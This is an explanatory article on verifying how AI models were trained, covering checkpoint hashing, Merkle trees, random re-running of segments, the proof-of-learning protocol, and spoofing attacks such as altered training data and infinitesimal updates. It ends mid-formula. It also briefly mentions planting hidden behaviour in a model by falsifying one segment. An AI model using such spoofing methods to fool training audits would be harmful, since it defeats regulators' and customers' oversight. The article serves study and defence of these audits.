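# Verifying AI training by hashing checkpoints and re-running random segments

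## How hashing and re-running can stand in for a proof

Verifying AI training means checking, from the outside, how a developer produced a model. A model's weights are a long list of numbers with no readable record of the data or computation that went into them, so customers, rival firms and regulators mostly take the developer's word. Since 2021, researchers have proposed protocols that replace some of this trust with a check. To support a claim about its training, the developer (the prover) saves the state of the run at regular intervals and publishes a short fingerprint of each one. The party checking the claim (the verifier) picks a few segments of the run at random, repeats them on its own hardware, and checks whether its results match the prover's.

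The method sits between two older ideas. The first is for the verifier to repeat the entire run, which is simple but far too expensive for large models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) write in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government auditing this way would need as much computing as all AI developers combined. The second is for the prover to supply a succinct proof, a short cryptographic certificate that anyone can check far faster than they could repeat the computation. Such proofs are hard to produce, and Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, judged them usually too slow to be practical for training.

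### The claim, and the chain it describes

The prover claims that these weights result from running this code, with these settings, on this data in this order. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud formalized this claim under the name proof-of-training-data. The prover has trained weights W* on an ordered dataset D*, using hyperparameters M* (the model design, the optimizer, the random seeds and so on). It hands over a dataset, the hyperparameters and a witness, which is a supporting record of the computation. Under a valid protocol, the verifier accepts an honest account with probability at least 1 − δ₁. If the prover names a dataset D that differs from D*, the verifier must reject with probability at least 1 − δ₂, however much feasible computation the prover used to forge the account. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be well below one half. Choi and colleagues offer heuristic tests as a step toward this standard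 and do not claim to have reached it.

Re-running works because training is a chain of small updates. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, the computer takes a batch of training examples, works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that the model's error on the batch shrinks, and takes a small step that way:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the average error on the batch, ∇L its gradient, and η the size of the step. Most modern optimizers also carry information from step to step, such as running averages of past gradients. In Liu and Sharma's notation, a step is a function f that takes the weights θᵢ, the optimizer state sᵢ and the batch dᵢ, and returns θᵢ₊₁ and sᵢ₊₁. The function uses nothing else from earlier steps, so anyone who has the complete state at step 5,000 and the batches that follow can continue the training without having seen the first 5,000 steps.

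A checkpoint is a saved copy of the complete training state at one step (weights, optimizer state and random seeds), and a segment is the set of steps between two consecutive checkpoints. A run of N segments therefore has N + 1 checkpoints. To check a segment, the verifier loads its opening checkpoint, re-runs training on the stated batches, and compares the resulting state with the closing checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly because GPUs do not always repeat a calculation bit for bit, so most protocols accept any distance below a fixed threshold.

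Checking individual segments can support a claim about the whole run. Suppose the first checkpoint is legitimate and the last is the model in question. If honest training along the stated path would have produced a different model, at least one segment in between must be false. This argument requires each segment to start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended. In *SciCheck*, a system for checking training runs in scientific work, the prover records a start and an end for each segment. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their protocol as described does not compare each end with the next start, so a prover could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. Comparing the hashes at each join would prevent this.

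The first checkpoint needs its own safeguard, because a prover could claim that its random starting weights happened to equal the final ones, which would leave no training to re-run. Choi and colleagues treat this as a uniqueness problem, where uniqueness means that a prover cannot find a second training history that leads to the same weights. Re-running tests the other requirement, faithfulness, by exposing checkpoints that could not have come from the stated data.

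### Hashes and Merkle trees

The prover has to fix its whole record of checkpoints before the verifier chooses which segments to check. Otherwise, it could wait for the choice, compute only those segments honestly, and skip the rest. One checkpoint of a large model can run to terabytes, so the prover uses a cryptographic hash function to fix the record without sending every checkpoint.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard choice, returns 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is a single word or a terabyte of weights. Anyone can recompute the output, and changing one bit of the input changes the output completely. The function is cryptographic because nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. Publishing a file's hash therefore commits the publisher to that file. If the publisher later reveals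 the file, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash, and a substitute will not match. Until then, the hash reveals practically nothing about a large set of weights.

Hashing all the checkpoints together into one value would commit the prover to the run, but the verifier would then need every checkpoint in order to check any of them. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. Take eight checkpoints, C0 to C7. The prover hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains:

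```
                  root
         h0123           h4567
       h01    h23      h45    h67
      h0 h1  h2 h3    h4 h5  h6 h7
      C0 C1  C2 C3    C4 C5  C6 C7
```

In the diagram, h5 is the hash of C5, h45 is the hash of h4 and h5 joined together, and so on up to the root. The prover publishes only the root.

Suppose the verifier asks for C5. The prover sends C5 with three hashes, h4, h67 and h0123, which together form the opening path. The verifier hashes C5 to get h5, joins it to h4 and hashes to get h45, joins that to h67 and hashes to get h4567, and finally joins h0123 and h4567 and hashes to get the root. If the result equals the published root, C5 is the checkpoint that the prover committed to, in the position it claimed. A forged C5 would pass only if it produced a hash collision at some step. To re-run the segment from C4 to C5, the verifier needs both checkpoints. Their hashes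 combine directly into h45, so h67 and h0123 are enough to open them together.

The path grows by one hash each time the number of items doubles. A run of 10,000 segments has 10,001 checkpoints, so its path is 14 hashes long. That is 448 bytes, which is negligible compared with the size of the checkpoint.

Commitments of this kind are commonly used for more than checkpoints. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which covers tampering with audio models' training data, each leaf of the Merkle tree is a hash of a sample's identifier, its label and the fingerprints of its files, so flipping a single label changes the root. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol that records training tasks on a blockchain, keeps model states, optimizer states and datasets in ordinary storage and puts only their Merkle roots on the chain. For re-running, the prover has to commit to the data as well as the checkpoints. Otherwise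 it could choose the batches afterwards and might look for data that happens to connect two invented checkpoints. The commitment should cover the whole training transcript, which consists of the checkpoints, data order, hyperparameters, code and seeds.

### Why the draw comes after the commitment

Once the transcript is fixed, the verifier chooses segments at random, asks the prover to open them and re-runs them. The strength of this spot check depends on the prover not knowing the choice in advance. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg's survey of proof systems, explains that a prover that knows the queries beforehand can likewise arrange its answers to fool the verifier. In training, a prover that knew which 300 segments the verifier would re-run could compute only those and invent the rest.

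A verifier who deals directly with the prover can wait for the Merkle root and then pick segments at random. When no single verifier is present, the randomness has to come from elsewhere. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues suggest using the hash of the next block on a public ledger, which does not exist when the prover commits. Deriving the draw from the prover's own root is convenient but risky, because a prover that disliked the draw could change one harmless byte in the transcript, recompute a few hashes and get a new root with a new draw. If a cheat escapes one draw in twenty, about twenty attempts will usually be enough, and they take very little computation.

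To save storage, Nguyen and colleagues have the prover commit one epoch (one full pass over the training data) at a time, then keep only the segments drawn for checking. They note that if the total number of draws is fixed and the prover sees them epoch by epoch, it can fabricate the rest of the run once the last draw has appeared, because it knows that nobody will check it.

### How many segments to re-run

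Say that m of the N segments are false and that the verifier re-runs k of them, chosen at random without repeats. Any particular false segment lands in the sample with probability k/N and escapes it with probability 1 − k/N. The cheat succeeds only if all m escape, and treating these escapes as independent gives

P(all escape) ≈ (1 − k/N)ᵐ.

False segments do not escape detection quite independently. Once one has escaped, the k draws fall on the remaining N − 1 segments, so the next is slightly more likely to be caught. The exact probability that all m escape is the product of (N − k − i)/(N − i) for i from 0 to m − 1. This never exceeds the approximation, so the simple formula never overstates the chance of catching at least one. Nguyen and colleagues reach an equivalent rule by considering the draws instead of the false segments. If a share s of the run is false, each draw misses it with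 probability 1 − s, and k draws all miss with probability at most (1 − s)ᵏ.

If m = 100 of a run's N = 10,000 segments are false and the verifier re-runs 300 segments, or 3% of them, the formula gives a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, chance of missing every false segment. The exact figure is 4.7%, so the verifier catches the fraud about 95% of the time. If only one segment is false, the same 300 re-runs catch it 3% of the time.

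| False segments (of 10,000) | Chance that 300 re-runs catch the fraud | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | practically certain | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

For frauds that take up a fixed share of the run, the number of re-runs needed hardly depends on how long the run is. The same arithmetic has long been used in audits of cloud storage, where a client checks that a server still holds its file. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues) gives the example of a file of 10,000 blocks, 1% of which the server has corrupted. Checking 460 random blocks detects the damage with probability above 99%, and about 460 would also be enough for a file a thousand times larger. Similarly, if a prover cuts its run into 100,000 short segments instead of 10,000 long ones, the verifier still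 needs only about 300 re-runs for a 95% chance of catching a 1% fraud. Those re-runs now repeat 0.3% of the training instead of 3%, though the prover needs ten times as many checkpoints. Finer cutting doesn't help against a fraud confined to a single step, because the chance of catching it equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats, however the run is divided.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule on small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Their simulated cheat trained honestly for part of the run and then committed its last genuine checkpoint repeatedly, so the weights stayed the same across each fabricated segment but changed when the segment was re-run. With ten segments re-run, the rule allows at most 35% of cheats to pass when a tenth of the run is fabricated, 3% when three tenths is, and 0.1% when half is. The measured rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero. In the worst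 case, 22 of 45 cheats passed, 21 of them because none of the segments drawn happened to be fabricated. In the other, the verifier re-ran a false segment but accepted it, because the prover had computed 35 of its 50 steps and the remaining error fell below a loose acceptance threshold. The rule's limits assume that every false segment fails when re-run, and a loose threshold weakens that assumption. The simulated cheats also made no attempt to construct checkpoints that would survive a re-run.

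Choi and colleagues model the prover as a "covert adversary", one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. A 95% chance of exposure strongly deters such a prover if it would lose more from exposure than it would gain by cheating, but a 3% chance seldom does. They acknowledge that any check using much less compute than the original training will almost surely miss a dataset that differs in only a few examples, so they concentrate on deviations that affect a substantial fraction of the data.

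### What a succinct proof offers instead

Succinct proofs have a great advantage over re-running random segments when only one step is false. Walfish and Blumberg explain how they work. The prover and verifier first translate the computation into a circuit, a network of elementary logical operations. The prover runs the circuit and records the value on every wire. A consistent set of values exists only if the claimed output is correct, but checking the values one by one would take as long as the original computation. So the prover encodes the record as a much longer string in which a fault anywhere in the computation shows up at a large share of positions. In the sampling rule, this turns m = 1 into a large m. The verifier looks at a few random positions and rejects the proof if they are inconsistent. A theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs, with later refinements, implies that three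 randomly chosen bits of a suitable encoding are enough for a basic check, which the verifier can repeat until the chance of error is as small as required.

Ateniese and colleagues use a milder version of this idea for stored files. They add an error-correcting code that can repair small damage, so only damage to many blocks is irreparable, and random checks then find it. Re-running has no equivalent of this code, so one false segment among ten thousand is still easy for random checks to miss.

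Some succinct proofs follow the order described above, in which the prover commits to the encoded record with a Merkle root before random queries arrive. These proofs, called STARKs (scalable transparent arguments of knowledge), rely on hash functions. Many SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge) rely instead on elliptic curves, algebraic structures in which multiplying a point by a secret number is easy but recovering the number from the result is infeasible for ordinary computers. A pairing is a function on two such points that lets the verifier check a product of hidden numbers without learning them. Pairing-based proofs are very small. Spark's *Verifiable Computation*, a vendor's glossary entry and so only a rough guide, gives 200 bytes to 1.5 kilobytes for SNARKs and 45 to 200 kilobytes for STARKs. Most SNARKs also need a trusted setup, a one-time procedure that derives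 public parameters from a secret, and anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs. STARKs are called transparent because they need only public randomness.

The two families also differ in how they would fare against a large quantum computer. Such a machine could run Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers and solves the elliptic-curve problem just described in a time that grows only modestly with the size of the numbers, so it would break pairing-based SNARKs. Grover's algorithm, which finds one item among M possibilities in roughly √M quantum steps, would cut the search for an input with a given 256-bit hash from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still out of reach. Cryptographers therefore regard STARKs, and hash commitments generally, as post-quantum, meaning believed secure against such a machine. The computing resources either attack would need in practice are a separate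 question.

### Who trained first, what was computed, and whether a rule was kept

A verifier may want to settle quite different questions with the same apparatus, and the sampling rule does not serve them equally well.

Hashing and re-running can help settle a dispute in which a company finds its model in a competitor's hands and both claim to have trained it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the first protocol of this family, addresses this dispute. The prover signs its training record and has it timestamped or placed on a public ledger, so that a thief cannot copy the record and claim to have published it first. Re-running adds evidence that the earlier record describes real training, since a thief could otherwise register an invented history for a stolen model.

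Spot checks can also test whether somebody did the computation they claim, such as a contractor paid to train a model or a scientist whose paper reports a run. They work well when the motive for cheating is to save money. A contractor who wants to skip 1% of the work has to falsify about 1% of the segments, and the verifier catches that 95% of the time by repeating 3% of the run. Spot checks work less well against sabotage, because somebody who plants a hidden behaviour in the model may need to falsify only one segment. For the runs that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the chance of selecting that segment was between 1.5% and 12%.

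The hardest question is whether a developer kept a rule, such as a ban on certain training data or a limit on computing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, explains why this is harder to verify than ownership. In an ownership dispute, the protocol has to resist only forgers who spend less than the training cost, since a forger who spends as much could have trained its own model. A developer that has broken a rule already holds the true transcript, and it may be willing to pay twice the cost of the run for a false one that hides the breach. The breach may also be small, which puts it in the bottom rows of the table above. Even a perfect check covers only the runs that the developer has declared. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of their training transcripts as a first step, but grants that this would not prove that they had trained no other models in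 secret. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list verifying training data, verifying computing workloads and proof of learning as separate open problems.

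## Proof-of-learning, the first protocol (2021)

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle who trained a disputed model. The model's owner would act as the prover, and a court or another trusted arbitrator as the verifier. They define the owner as whoever spent the computation to train the model. On average, therefore, checking a training record must take no more computation than training the model did, and forging a record that passes must take at least as much as training. A developer who spreads training across untrusted machines can also use the protocol, with each machine as a prover and the developer as the verifier.

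An ownership claim has to rest on the history of the training, because a stolen copy would pass a test of the model's quality as easily as the original. Reuel and colleagues describe one such test, which Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in the same year. A verifier with little computing power questions a stronger prover to find out whether a model's error is close to the lowest achievable.

Jia and colleagues assume that the forger has the stolen weights and the full training dataset, which it may alter, and knows the architecture, the optimizer and the other settings. The forger does not know the random choices behind the original run, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches, and cannot reproduce the small numerical noise that the original hardware added. The intermediate weights depend on both, so Jia and colleagues regard them as a secret that only the real trainer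 has.

### The four-part record

During training the prover saves a record that Jia and colleagues write as (W, I, H, A).

| Part | What the prover saves | How the verifier uses it |
|---|---|---|
| W | The model's weights, every k steps | To start each re-run and to judge its result |
| I | Which training examples went into each batch | To rebuild the batches in the right order |
| H | A signature of each batch's data | To check that nobody has swapped the data |
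| A | Metadata: learning rate, optimizer, architecture, loss function | To repeat the updates with the same settings |

A run of E epochs with S steps each has T = E·S steps, and k is the number of steps in a segment. The published algorithm saves only the weights at each checkpoint, so with most modern optimizers the prover would also have to save the optimizer state.

The data signatures matter most when the prover wants to keep its dataset private. The prover can publish only the signatures and reveal a batch only when the verifier asks for it, which Jia and colleagues call lazy verification. The signatures keep the prover from choosing its data after the fact.

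Before publishing the record, the prover encrypts it with the verifier's public key and signs the result with its own private key. The encryption lets only the verifier read the record, so a thief can't copy the weights from it. Because the encryption uses the verifier's key, the prover must know who the verifier will be before publishing. Both steps use public-key cryptography, and a later section covers its weakness against quantum computers.

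Jia and colleagues considered using Merkle trees to shrink the record but decided against it. The verifier's weights never match the prover's exactly, so the hashes would differ however close the weights were. This objection doesn't apply if the prover reveals the committed checkpoints themselves. The tree would then reduce what the prover publishes, but the prover would still have to store every checkpoint.

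### Checking the starting weights

The verifier begins with the first checkpoint, in case a thief presents stolen weights as a lucky random start.

Developers usually draw starting weights at random from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on the size of the layer. The prover names the distribution it used from a public list, so that it cannot invent one to fit. The verifier then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer. This test finds the largest gap, across all values x, between the share of the layer's weights below x and the share that the claimed distribution predicts. From this gap, the verifier calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the claim is true. Jia and colleagues reject the starting weights if any layer's p-value is below 0.01.

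The test was tried on two image-recognition networks. ResNet-20 was trained to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into 10 classes, and the larger ResNet-50 to sort those of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training images, and each network trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, with 128 images per step. ResNet-20 failed the test after an average of seven steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both were still classifying images barely better than chance. A thief therefore cannot pass off even a slightly trained network as a random start.

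Testing every layer separately also produces false alarms. If a network has 20 independent layers and each has a 1% chance of failing by bad luck, about 18% of honest starts will fail. Jia and colleagues suggest a stricter cut-off when the layers are not independent, but this example shows that independent layers need one too. The test also ignores how the values are arranged within a layer, so it can show that they have the right spread but not that they were drawn at random.

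Many developers start from pretrained weights, and they would fail the test even if they were honest. Jia and colleagues therefore propose a chain of trust. The prover supplies a proof-of-learning for the model it started from, another for that model's own starting point, and so on back to random weights. The verifier keeps a list of accepted proofs so that it doesn't have to check them again. A new chain's chance of passing is the product of its proofs' chances. If an honest proof passes 95% of the time, a chain of ten unchecked proofs passes only about 60% of the time.

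### How large an error to accept

If re-running a segment from the checkpoint Wₜ gives the verifier the weights W′ₜ₊ₖ, it accepts the segment when

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the acceptance threshold. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a paper on whether a developer can disprove claims that it trained on particular data, defines a valid record as one in which every step meets a condition of this kind. A verifier that re-runs only some segments can therefore accept a record that is not valid. Jia and colleagues call a record that passes in this way a structurally correct spoof.

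The threshold has to be above the errors that honest re-runs produce and well below the distance between unrelated models. To measure that distance, which they call the reference distance or d_ref, Jia and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same design and data but different starting weights and batch orders, then compared the finished weights. Dividing the largest reproduction error in a run by d_ref gives a normalized error. It is 0 if the re-run matches the original exactly and 1 if the re-run ends as far from the original as an unrelated model would.

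The figures below use the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between weights. Every re-run used the same starting weights, batches and settings as the original.

| Normalized ℓ2 reproduction error | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Whole run at once | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Whole run, deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

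Repeating the whole CIFAR-10 run thus gave a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. The cause is noise from the hardware and low-level software, which Jia and colleagues write as a random term zₜ added at each step:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ) + zₜ

The noise in one step is tiny, but it slightly changes the weights, which slightly changes the next gradient. That pushes the weights of the two runs a little further apart, and over 78,000 steps the runs diverge.

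Jia and colleagues also analyze this drift using entropy, which measures how many different paths a random process might take. They prove that if the noise at each step is independent and has entropy H(z), the entropy of the whole run grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. The theorem does not measure how far apart those paths end, since entropy would grow just as fast even if training kept pulling the weights back to the same place. The evidence that the runs end far apart comes from the experiments.

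Checking one segment at a time avoids the noise that would build up over a full re-run, because the verifier starts from the prover's own checkpoint. That checkpoint already contains the noise from all earlier steps, so the verifier has to tolerate only the noise from the k steps in the segment. The error still grows with k, so a threshold suited to one checkpoint interval may be wrong for another.

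Jia and colleagues also tried to remove the noise by using deterministic versions of operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. This cut the whole-run error by about 40% for ResNet-20, but it made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not reduce the error for ResNet-50, probably because most of that network's randomness came from sources these settings did not control. Checkpointing ResNet-20 once per epoch gave smaller errors than the deterministic whole run, without slowing training.

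δ has to lie between the two limits. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the protocol, sets it at about a hundredth of the distance between independent models, or about 0.01 on the normalized scale. For checks of a single step, this is ten times the error on CIFAR-10 and five times the error on CIFAR-100.

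The margin matters because the verifier makes many comparisons and an honest prover has to pass all of them. If the verifier re-runs five segments in each of 200 epochs, it makes 1,000 comparisons. Even if only one in 10,000 honest segments exceeded the threshold, the verifier would reject about 10% of honest provers.

To calibrate using the literal definition of d_ref, the verifier would have to train two models to completion to check one. Jia and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that needs less compute, which is to set δ to the average size of a few updates from the run, and suggest that the law could fix acceptable ranges. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that includes several of the protocol's designers, conclude in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that nobody can yet choose the threshold optimally. That would require a precise model of how hardware noise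 affects training, and none exists.

### Re-running only the largest updates

For each epoch, the verifier measures the distance between consecutive checkpoints and re-runs only the Q segments with the largest distances.

Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, since a large step can overshoot the point that training is heading towards. A forger who has skipped the training still has to get from random initial weights to the stolen ones, and Jia and colleagues expected this to show up as an unusually large update.

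The paper tests the idea on a forged record made by splicing two honest ones. The first came from training a new network from a random start for some number of steps. The second came from taking a finished model, which stood in for the stolen one, and training it for one more epoch. The joined record contains only one false step, the jump from the new network to the stolen weights. That jump was about as large as d_ref and much larger than any honest update, so re-running the largest update in each epoch, 200 steps in all, is enough to expose it. A verifier that picked 200 steps at random would find the jump with probability 1/390, or about 0.26%.

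The largest-updates rule addresses the main weakness of random spot checks, which usually miss a single false segment. But a forger can predict and influence which updates the rule selects, which isn't possible with a random draw. Jia and colleagues note that a forger who knows Q could make Q genuine updates in every epoch with an enormous learning rate. These would top the ranking, so the verifier would never check the false update. They suggest raising Q, re-running some random segments as well, or testing the model's accuracy at intervals, since such large updates would probably damage it. Fang and colleagues treat the rule as a point of attack because it lets the forger decide which updates the verifier checks.

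### What a check costs

The verifier's time is O(E·Q·k·C), where E is the number of epochs, Q is the number of segments checked per epoch, k is the number of steps in a segment and C is the time one step takes. If an epoch has S steps, the verifier repeats a fraction Q·k/S of the training. The size of the record is (E·S/k)·|W|, where |W| is the size of one set of weights.

Take S = 390, k = 10 and Q = 5. Each epoch has 39 segments, and the verifier re-runs five of them. This is 50 steps out of 390, or about 13% of the training. Over 200 epochs it repeats 10,000 of the 78,000 steps, and the prover has to store 7,800 checkpoints. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which take up roughly 1.1 megabytes at four bytes each, so the record comes to 8.4 gigabytes. Other settings shift the burden between the two parties:

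| Steps per segment (k) | Segments re-run per epoch (Q) | Share of training repeated | Checkpoints stored | Record for ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.26% | 78,000 | 84 GB |
| 10 | 1 | 2.6% | 7,800 | 8.4 GB |
| 10 | 5 | 13% | 7,800 | 8.4 GB |
| 390 | 1 | 100% | 200 | 0.2 GB |

Storing each weight in two bytes instead of four halves the record and, according to Jia and colleagues, adds very little error. They also point out that developers commonly save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, so a record with k = S needs no extra storage. But each epoch is then a single segment, so a verifier that re-runs the largest segment of every epoch repeats the entire run.

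The verifier also needs the training data for each segment it re-runs. Because the batches change from epoch to epoch, it gradually sees most of the dataset. Jia and colleagues estimate the expected share as 1 − (1 − Q·k/S)ᴱ, which is practically all of the data with k = 10 and Q = 5, and still about 40% with k = 1 and Q = 1. They suggest that a prover with confidential data could use multi-party computation, in which two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs, though this would take more computation.

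### The argument that forging costs as much as training

Jia and colleagues examined forgers who work backwards from the stolen weights and forgers who train forwards in their direction.

To work backwards, a forger has to undo an update. Given Wₜ, it looks for earlier weights Wₜ₋₁ that satisfy

Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁) = 0

The unknown Wₜ₋₁ also appears inside the gradient, and nobody knows a formula that solves the equation for a deep network, so the forger has to guess, test the guess and improve it. Every test requires a gradient, which takes about as much computation as a training step, so undoing a step takes at least as much computation as the step itself. In experiments with LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, undoing steps took at least ten times as many gradient calculations as training.

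A forger might save effort by undoing fewer, larger steps, but on LeNet-5 errors grew quickly once the learning rate exceeded 0.0001. On the larger networks, undoing 50 steps gave normalized ℓ2 errors of 0.048 for CIFAR-10 and 0.016 for CIFAR-100, both above a threshold of 0.01, though the second only narrowly. Under the ℓ1 distance, which sums the absolute differences between weights, the CIFAR-100 error was only 0.005 and would have passed. Checking the reconstructed starting weights could still catch these forgeries, since at least one layer in each network clearly failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

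A forger who trains forwards could add a penalty to the loss function that pulls the weights towards the stolen ones. The verifier would notice, because the penalty refers to final weights that the run has not yet produced, and the protocol allows only recognized training algorithms. Jia and colleagues add that a forger cannot hide this pull in the training data, because the distance between the current weights and the stolen ones does not depend on the next batch. But the distance after the update does depend on that batch, so a forger can in principle adjust the batch to bring the weights closer to a target. Jia and colleagues tried search methods that do not use gradients and found that they required far more computation than training. They did not test gradient-based methods.

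Their argument is strongest against a forger who tries to recreate the original record. They prove that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one, so a forger has a negligible chance of finding the same path again. But a forger only needs a record that passes, and the many possible paths may make one easier to find. The entropy argument also depends on hardware noise. If training repeated bit for bit, H(z) would be zero and entropy would not grow, although undoing a step would still require computing a gradient.

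The claim about computation is also narrower than the protocol needs. Jia and colleagues conjecture that undoing a run by numerical root-finding, the guess-and-improve method described above, will always take at least as much computation as training. But a forger does not have to solve the update equation exactly, because the verifier accepts anything within δ. The forger can also alter the data or claim a shorter run than the owner's.

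The protocol's designers compared it to proof-of-work, in which a computer shows that it has spent effort by solving a puzzle based on a hash function. Cryptographers have spent decades trying to reverse such functions, but researchers had not tested the difficulty of reversing gradient descent as thoroughly. Fang and colleagues found that proving the protocol secure would require settling an open question in learning theory, which is whether a forger who knows a model's final weights is limited to one particular training path. By then, researchers had found spoofs that took less computation than the training they claimed.

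## Spoofing attacks on proof-of-learning and the repairs

The first published spoofs appeared in the same year as the protocol. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, exploited the forger's freedom to alter the training data, which Jia and colleagues had conceded.

### Altering the data to fit the checkpoints

In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the forger invents the checkpoints first and then looks for data that would produce them, the reverse of honest training. The search method is the one used to make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly so that a model misclassifies them. It changes the images in a batch until training on them gives the update needed to reach the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues had expected finding such data to take more computation than training.

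In Attack 1, the forger trains honestly from a random start for a short while, then tries to alter the last batch so that a single update produces the stolen weights. That update has to cover most of the distance between two unrelated models, and the search for a suitable batch failed. After about the same running time as honest training, the normalized ℓ2 error on CIFAR-10 was 0.28, compared with 0.03 for an honest record. Zhang and colleagues call this version a strawman.

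Fang and colleagues could not make Attack 1 converge either. They point out that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 components, so altering an image can produce only a tiny subset of the possible updates. A batch of 128 images has about 393,000 values, which weakens this argument for ResNet-20. The argument is stronger for ResNet-50, which has more than 20 million weights.

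Attack 2 places a much weaker requirement on the data. The forger spaces checkpoints evenly along the straight line from the starting weights to the stolen ones, so that each lies within the acceptance threshold δ of the next, and alters the images to make the gradient almost zero. When the verifier re-runs a segment, the weights hardly move from the opening checkpoint, which is already close to the closing one, so the verifier accepts the segment. To shorten the line, the forger draws starting weights from a permitted distribution and arranges them in the same rank order as the stolen weights, with the largest draw where the stolen model has its largest weight. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not detect this arrangement.

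Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations for each claimed step, one for the update and three for each of ten rounds of altering the images. The owner's run took 78,000 gradient computations, so the forgery takes less computation if it claims fewer than about 2,516 steps. In timed tests on CIFAR-10, Attack 2 was faster than honest training and had smaller errors on all four distance measures when it claimed between 1,000 and 4,000 steps. On CIFAR-100 the range was 1,300 to 1,700. Attack 3, which alters all the batches in a segment together, widened the ranges to 1,000 to 6,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 to 4,000 on CIFAR-100. The attacks also worked when the forger used a half of CIFAR-10 that the owner had not trained on.

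Fang and colleagues object that these results depend on letting the forger choose the checkpoint interval, which the verifier should set. Zhang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and, on CIFAR-100, used a threshold of 0.1, a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues cut both the interval and the threshold by a factor of ten, Attack 2 did not converge on CIFAR-100. Even a perfectly predicted image produces a small gradient, because the software adds small constants to keep the arithmetic stable. Shorter intervals therefore make Attack 2 much harder, but they require storing more checkpoints.

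### Why a fixed threshold accepts tiny updates

Fang and colleagues then found a spoof that needs no altered data. Their infinitesimal update attack uses the same line of checkpoints but records a learning rate so small that any data at all would barely move the weights. Write g for the update in the record, from one checkpoint to the next, and g′ for the update that the verifier gets by re-running the segment. Both start from the same checkpoint, so the reproduction error is ‖g − g′‖, and the triangle inequality gives

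‖g − g′‖ ≤ ‖g‖ + ‖g′‖.

If both updates are much shorter than δ, the error is below δ whichever way they point, so the verifier accepts the segment whether or not the updates agree.

The spoof was tested on the protocol's original networks and settings, with five repeats. The verifier re-ran every update and accepted normalized errors up to 0.008. The spoof passed on both networks with errors far below that limit, because the forger can divide the distance from a new network to the stolen weights among many segments. That distance is about 1 on the normalized scale, so with 7,800 segments each update has a length of about 0.00013, 60 times smaller than the limit. Attack 2 also passed at 0.008, with larger errors, so it is still a threat despite its sensitivity to the settings.

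Fang and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs the network once to get its predictions. They count a backward pass, which computes the gradient, as two forward passes, so an honest training step takes three. For Attack 2, they timed the published code and found that each round of altering the images takes the equivalent of about 43 forward passes, because the forger has to differentiate the gradient. The table applies their formulas to a segment of ten steps, with ten rounds of alteration.

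| Record | Forward passes per segment | With k steps and n rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 30 | 3k |
| Attack 2 | 4,310 | (43n + 1)·k |
| Attack 3 | 431 | 43n + 1 |
| Infinitesimal updates | at most 1 | 1 |

Attack 2 can still take less compute than the original run if it claims far fewer steps. By this count, it must claim fewer than about 540 steps, although Zhang and colleagues' timings put the limit near 4,000 on CIFAR-10. The infinitesimal attack doesn't have this limit. Forging all 7,800 segments takes at most 7,800 forward passes, about 3% of the 234,000 that honest training takes.

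Lowering δ enough to catch such small updates would also make the verifier reject honest ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest a looser threshold early in training and a tighter one later, when honest errors are smaller. They concede that a forger could respond by placing its later checkpoints closer together. A verifier might also reject implausibly small learning rates, but a forger could then return to altering the data.

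### Comparing the error with the size of the update

The repair that Fang and colleagues propose is to measure the error against the distance that the weights moved. The verifier accepts a segment when

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

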